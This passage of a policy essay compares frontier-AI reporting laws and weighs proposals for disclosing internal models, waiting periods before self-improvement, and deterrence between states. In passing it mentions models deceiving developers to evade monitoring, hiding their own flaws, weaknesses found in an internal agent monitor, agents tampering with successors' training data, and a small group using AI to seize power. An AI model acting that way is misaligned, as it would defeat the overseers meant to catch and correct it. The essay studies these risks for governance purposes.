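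| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Yes | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Risk summaries every three months; incidents within 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act | Mostly only if the model is meant for the market | The European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of knowing that training will meet it |
| The US executive order of June 2026 | Only before a public release, and only if the company volunteers | The federal government | Up to a month before release |

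California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which also protects some whistleblowers. The act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A company must publish a report on a frontier model's risks when it deploys the model, which means letting outsiders use it for more than evaluation. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos would therefore seem to count as deployment, since the selected organisations used it to find flaws in their software. A model used only by Anthropic's staff would need no public report.

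The large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law restricts these summaries to officials who need to know and exempts them from public-records requests. It also lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries of internal risk. Three months between summaries is a long time at the current pace, since time horizons would grow 1.8 times in that period on the 3.6-month doubling trend.

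The 15-day reporting deadline applies only to "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Crossing a capability threshold would not count by itself, however large the jump. The penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

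Military work could fall outside California's law altogether. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A company working on a secret government project might therefore have less to report to California than one working on a project of its own.

New York has copied much of this. The law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms that the compute and revenue thresholds are the same as California's. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter but can start later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the governor's memo set the 72 hours to start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, whereas California's 15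 days start when the developer discovers it. A company that took a month to decide whether an event was an incident could still meet New York's deadline.

New York adds an earlier duty. Large developers must file a statement with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement identifies the company and, if it is privately held, its owners. This would help reveal an unknown developer, but officials already know who runs OpenAI and Anthropic.

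The European rule can give the earliest notice because it depends on training compute, but the notice provides little information about a model's abilities. The AI Act's preamble excludes models used only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A research model that a company never meant to sell would probably fall outside the rules. The Act also excludes military uses. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice send the Commission a safety report by the time they release a model, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

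The American executive order is the weakest of the four for this purpose. It set up federal vetting of the most advanced models for national security risks, for up to a month before their public release, but the Associated Press notes that participation is voluntary. Officials could learn about a model up to a month before the public, but only if it was already due for release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei went further, calling for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

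California has also begun to prepare for outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026, according to CIO Dive. One covers how independent organisations can check AI models against state law, and the other sets up a register of auditors. Neither requires a frontier company to hire an auditor, but Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, expects them to lead to more required audits.

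Suppose a company's internal model crosses a dangerous threshold on 1 February and the company decides not to release it. California might get a summary by the end of April, and New York at about the same time. The European Commission might have heard of the training run months earlier if the company had meant to sell the model in Europe. The federal government might hear nothing. None of these rules would require anyone to tell the public, and the company would decide how frank its summaries were. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that a company could easily game a required risk report, and points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California alongside its own safety policy.

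### The case against training AGI in secret

Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project makes the fullest argument that the public should know about internal models. He expects that by default a company would keep AGI secret for some months while using it to build better systems.

His first objection is that too few people would be checking whether the system was trustworthy. Perhaps a few dozen would have that job, and a similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which worries to take seriously. Some flaws lead a model to hide them, and a single flaw of that kind could be catastrophic if the model was more capable than its overseers and had broad access to the company's computers. The same few people might also want to believe that the risks they had already taken were justified.

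Ordinary models provide some evidence for this. In three weeks, two outsiders found new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. Kokotajlo thinks openness would multiply safety effort by a factor of between ten and a thousand. The upper figure is hard to believe, because most newcomers would know much less about the model than the company's own staff, but even a few additional capable reviewers could matter.

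Kokotajlo also objects that if the secret system did work as intended, the small group in charge could use it to take control of the government, or for lesser abuses such as escaping trial for earlier reckless decisions. This risk depends on AI far beyond today's, so there is little evidence either way. He doesn't think involving the president would solve the problem. A company that feared being shut down would have good reason to brief the president early, so that any later whistleblower looked like a traitor. The White House would be slow to consult outside experts because each one might leak.

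Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy because he believed that openness would set off a race that the least careful competitor would win. He now thinks that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, so secrecy achieves less than he had supposed. He still wants to keep the weights secret, and says he is less sure of his particular policies than of the general argument.

Under the first of those policies, chief executives would promise not to train AGI in secret. Once a company's models reached certain benchmark scores, it would have to publish its best internal results on every important measure of ability. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to any model still in internal use. The company would publish its argument that the model was safe, and its employees could publicly criticise that argument without asking permission.

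Publishing the scores seems the easiest of these steps. If companies updated them monthly, outsiders would miss at most about 1.2-fold growth between updates, compared with 5.7-fold growth over a nine-month lag. Outsiders would still have to trust the companies' testing, including how much compute they let the models use. Evaluators already working inside the companies could rerun a random sample of the tests, which would make the scores much more credible without revealing how the companies trained their models.

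In its research update, OpenAI made the related argument that the law should require AI companies to track and publicly report signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors. Some of the signs it published were simple. In October its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep those agents for three months. Measures like these reveal almost nothing about methods, but a company could choose the ones that suited it unless a regulator set the list.

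### A waiting period, with or without a release

Slowing AI development is another way to gain time, besides reports that warn people sooner. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement, and control of the overall pace. The limit on self-improvement would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it to help develop more capable ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) repeats Amodei's comparison of this limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and notes that safety research would be exempt.

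Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version, of 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a dangerous level of ability once self-improvement takes off. At 14 days per generation, the total would be 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months at 60 to 90 days per generation.

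Even those totals are upper limits. Researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait, so the work would slow down but not stop. If the new model would have made them 20% faster, a 90-day wait would set the company back about 15 days. The delay grows as each model becomes more useful, and regulators would presumably want a delay most at that point.

A regulator would also have to know when training had finished and which model the researchers were using. Outsiders can't see either, but embedded evaluators with access to usage records could check both. The exemption for safety work might be harder to police, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually also makes it more useful.

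A waiting period gives outsiders early warning only if someone tells them it has begun. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes to ensure this by barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. A week earlier, Brinton argued in *If it's not safe for the public* that companies should use only released models in their internal research.

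Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen without such a rule. Preparing a release takes work that doesn't advance AI research, such as building misuse filters, dealing with lawyers and training the model to make slides. Releases may also become unpopular if each one threatens more jobs, whereas internal work attracts less attention.

One objection is that some models are too dangerous to release. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly think this of their newest ones. Patel replies that a model the company can't trust with the public is even less fit to design its successor, and that a company must solve the problems of public release before it can safely automate research. If monitors can't catch a model helping someone build a biological weapon, they are unlikely to catch a group of agents tampering with the next model's training data.

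This reply is convincing about the risk that the model itself might misbehave, but weaker about misuse. A perfectly obedient model could be safe with a few hundred vetted researchers but dangerous with a hundred million strangers, because some of them will keep looking for a way past its filters. Patel would let companies release a version that refuses dangerous requests, including requests for help with frontier AI research. For example, Anthropic could use Mythos internally if the more limited Fable was on sale. But the public could then test only the limited version, so it would learn least about the abilities the company was most worried about.

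Kokotajlo's plan to give monitored access to 10,000 researchers would avoid part of this trade-off. The researchers could study the full model with far less risk of misuse, though a group that size would almost certainly include someone careless or dishonest. But the plan would not let ordinary people see for themselves what AI can do, which Patel counts as one of the main benefits of a release.

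### What disclosure costs

All these proposals would help competitors to some degree. A published score shows rivals that a level of ability is possible. Working access also lets them train their own models on the model's answers, and details of methods would help them most. Public scores would therefore help competitors much less than Patel's rule, and neither requires a company to explain how it trained the model.

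How much harm a release would do depends on the size of the lead. If a 90-day wait stopped all progress, two generations of models would use up six months, the low end of Amodei's estimate of America's lead over China. In practice the loss would be smaller because a wait only slows research, but Chinese companies could also learn from the released models. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight competitors trailed the leading closed American models by just over four months. If competitors are already that close, secrecy protects less than the American companies suggest, though each month of secrecy is worth more to them.

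American companies face the same problem with one another. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, while Anthropic has put off training its next model and paused the general release of new frontier models. A rule that bound only the companies willing to accept it would give the others an advantage. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to a binding rule too, because the largest companies would help write it and smaller ones could not afford the lawyers to comply. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about keeping AI under control but doesn't discuss how to control the officials who would enforce the limit. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that companies losing ground to cheap open-weight models have a commercial interest in strict rules, though he thinks many of their safety concerns are genuine.

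Disclosure might also speed up a race. News that one company had nearly automated its research could persuade a rival, or a government, to cut corners. Secrecy can have the same effect. The United States started its own bomb project partly because it could not see how little Germany was doing. The Manhattan Project carried on even after the Strasbourg papers revealed more about the German effort, so openness probably does more good before governments have committed themselves.

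On balance, reporting internal scores to the public seems worthwhile now, because it reveals few methods and directly addresses the disclosure lag. A waiting period would be more valuable if AI's share of the research keeps growing, provided that independent evaluators can verify compliance and the rule applies to every leading company. The case for requiring a full public release is less clear, and it weakens as the potential for misuse grows.

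### Deterrence depends on visibility

Some strategists would rely on threats between countries instead of reporting rules. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) analyses a scenario in which no country pushes far ahead in AI because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the best-known version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), modelling it on nuclear deterrence. A country can make a credible threat against a dangerous project only if it can tell that the project exists and how far it has got.

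Barnett and Scher doubt such an arrangement would be stable. Security would have to be good enough to stop terrorists and criminals from stealing a model, yet poor enough to let foreign governments watch its progress and interfere. They think visibility is probably high for now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. Visibility would fall if developers needed fewer chips, or if AI companies reached the security level that RAND designed to keep out the most capable states. Protecting the weights could therefore make a rival government more nervous.

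Mistakes would also do more lasting harm. A legislature can repeal a law it passed in response to a false alarm, but a government that has bombed or hacked a foreign data centre on a 39% chance can't undo the attack. If the evidence consisted of several reports from one source, the real chance might have been 17%. The country under threat could reduce that danger by showing its rivals what its models can do, much as Kokotajlo wants companies to show the public. Amodei mentions that the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a first step. The two governments could use it to help explain an accident, but it won't reveal a project that one of them has decided to hide.
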